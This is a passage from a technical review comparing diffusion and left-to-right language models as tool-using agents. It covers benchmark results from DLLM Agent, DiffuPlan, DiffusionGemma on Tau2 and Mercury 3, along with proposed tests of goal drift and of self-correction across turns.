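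The tie may depend on the set-up, because later papers got lower scores with *DLLM-Searcher*. *Metacognitive Decoding*, for example, reports 37.1 percent on HotpotQA, compared with 60.4 percent in the original paper.

LLaDA-8B improved just as sharply at tool calls. It scored 11.6 percent on BFCL's live set in Lu and colleagues' test, and a version fine-tuned for *Metacognitive Decoding* scored 66.5 percent. The two tests used different samples of questions. The fine-tuning also targeted the benchmark's own tasks, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. LLaDA2.0-mini, a newer and larger diffusion model, scored 69.7 percent without that fine-tuning.

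*DLLM Agent* (Zhen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by fine-tuning a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same records of agents at work. Both models then answered 110 difficult Chinese-language questions by browsing the web.

| Measure | Left to right | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
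| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Runs with an explicit overall plan | 38% | 62% |
| Runs with an unreadable tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 59% | 66% |

The diffusion agent finished more than 30 percent sooner. On questions that both agents answered correctly, it backtracked less. Zhen and colleagues suggest that refining a whole message at once encourages earlier planning. This fits the data, but differences in the two models' training before their shared training could also explain the results.

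They also report that the left-to-right agent did better on questions that form a chain of facts, while the diffusion agent did better when several conditions had to hold at once. Each model got only 17 questions right (15.5 percent), spread over four types of question, so this pattern could easily be chance. An unreadable call didn't necessarily ruin a run, because the agent could make a valid one on a later turn.

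### Editing a plan between turns

Although an agent can't undo its actions, a program can let it rewrite its notes. *DiffuPlan* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) gave a search agent a plan it could edit between turns. The plan might read "Find who directed the film. Find where [director] was born." When a search reveals the director, the agent requests an edit. The program blanks the placeholder, and the diffusion model fills in the name based on both the plan and the search results below it.

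They compared this with an agent that writes each revised plan further down and leaves the old one in place. They also ran both versions on Ling-mini-2.0, the left-to-right model that developers had converted into LLaDA2.0-mini. All four agents received the same agent training. The scores, averaged over four question sets, measure word overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

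| Model | Revised plan added below | Plan edited in place |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-mini (diffusion) | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (left to right) | 49.5 | 50.0 |

Editing the plan in place helped the diffusion model more than the left-to-right model, and the gain was largest where the plan needed the most work. The gain was 0.2 points on questions where the agent that added new plans below the old ones never requested a change, and 7.1 points where that agent requested a new plan. But the best diffusion agent and the best left-to-right agent were only 0.2 points apart. A left-to-right model can also edit a plan in place by writing replacement text for the program to insert.

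The searches and their results stay in the context after an edit, so the agent still depends on what its old plan led it to look up. The edited transcript can also mislead a reader, because the director's name appears in a plan that seems to predate the search that found it. To see why the agent ran a particular search, a reader needs a copy of the plan from that turn.

### The same weights in two modes

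DiffusionGemma can generate text by diffusion or autoregressively with the same weights, so comparing its two modes comes closest to isolating the effect of the generation method. Google DeepMind tested both modes on Tau2, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the model talks with a customer and uses a company's tools. The table also includes the original Gemma 4.

| Job | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
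|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, thinking | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Airline, thinking | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Telecom, thinking | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |
| Retail, no thinking | 57.5 | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| Airline, no thinking | 49.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Telecom, no thinking | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |

On these tasks, the extra training that turned Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma lowered scores more than the switch from left-to-right generation to diffusion did. With thinking, DiffusionGemma scored 7.8 points below Gemma 4 even when it generated text left to right, and switching it to diffusion lowered its score by another 4.2 points on average. Without thinking, the two drops were 7.1 and 1.5 points.

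Even this comparison isn't fully controlled. The last stage of training rewarded good answers in few denoising steps, which favours the diffusion mode. But Google DeepMind lists the lack of diffusion training from scratch, the short conversion and the emphasis on speed as reasons for the lower scores. The diffusion mode also averaged about 4,000 tokens per answer on seven other benchmarks, compared with 5,200 from left to right, so it may lose some accuracy by reasoning more briefly.

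The scores count only completed jobs, so we can't tell from them whether the diffusion mode failed by repeating actions, misreading the customer or sending faulty tool calls. Diffusion models don't always get formatting wrong, though. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, DiffusionGemma had to extract data into strict JSON, and its draft settled within two or three steps because much of the format was predictable.

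### Mercury 3 and browser agents

Companies already use diffusion models as agents, mainly for speed. An agent calls its model many times, so short delays add up. The California company Inception released the diffusion model Mercury 3 in October 2026. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. On Inception's benchmarks, it beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two fast and relatively cheap models, while running four to eight times faster.

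Early customers use Mercury 3 for customer support, tutoring, live search and browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* quotes a co-founder of TinyFish AI, which builds web agents, on a trial in which Mercury 3 completed half of 50 navigation tasks on live websites, "significantly more" than GPT-6.1 Sol. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error on Mercury 3's completion rate is about 14 percentage points either way. Mercury 3 cost less per token than a frontier model but took as many steps, so the trial doesn't show the shorter runs that Zhen and colleagues saw.

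### What the agent tests leave out

None of these experiments tests how well a model keeps a goal or persona through a long conversation. A test could give a model a character or a long-term aim, let it talk for a hundred turns, and measure how far it drifts in each mode. The task-swapping experiment is the closest, but it covers only single decisions after a failure. LLaDA's preferences hardly changed with the task, which suggests it made little use of its stated goal at those points. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would keep to a goal it had been pursuing successfully.

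There is also no matched measurement of the own-error effect across turns. Retry loops resemble this effect, since the model's past action makes a bad action more likely, but the retry studies compare models with different training. Researchers could plant a failed tool call in a history, give that history to DiffusionGemma in both modes, and count how often each mode repeats the call. They could also plant a false statement in one of the model's earlier replies and check whether either mode corrects it when a tool returns contrary evidence.
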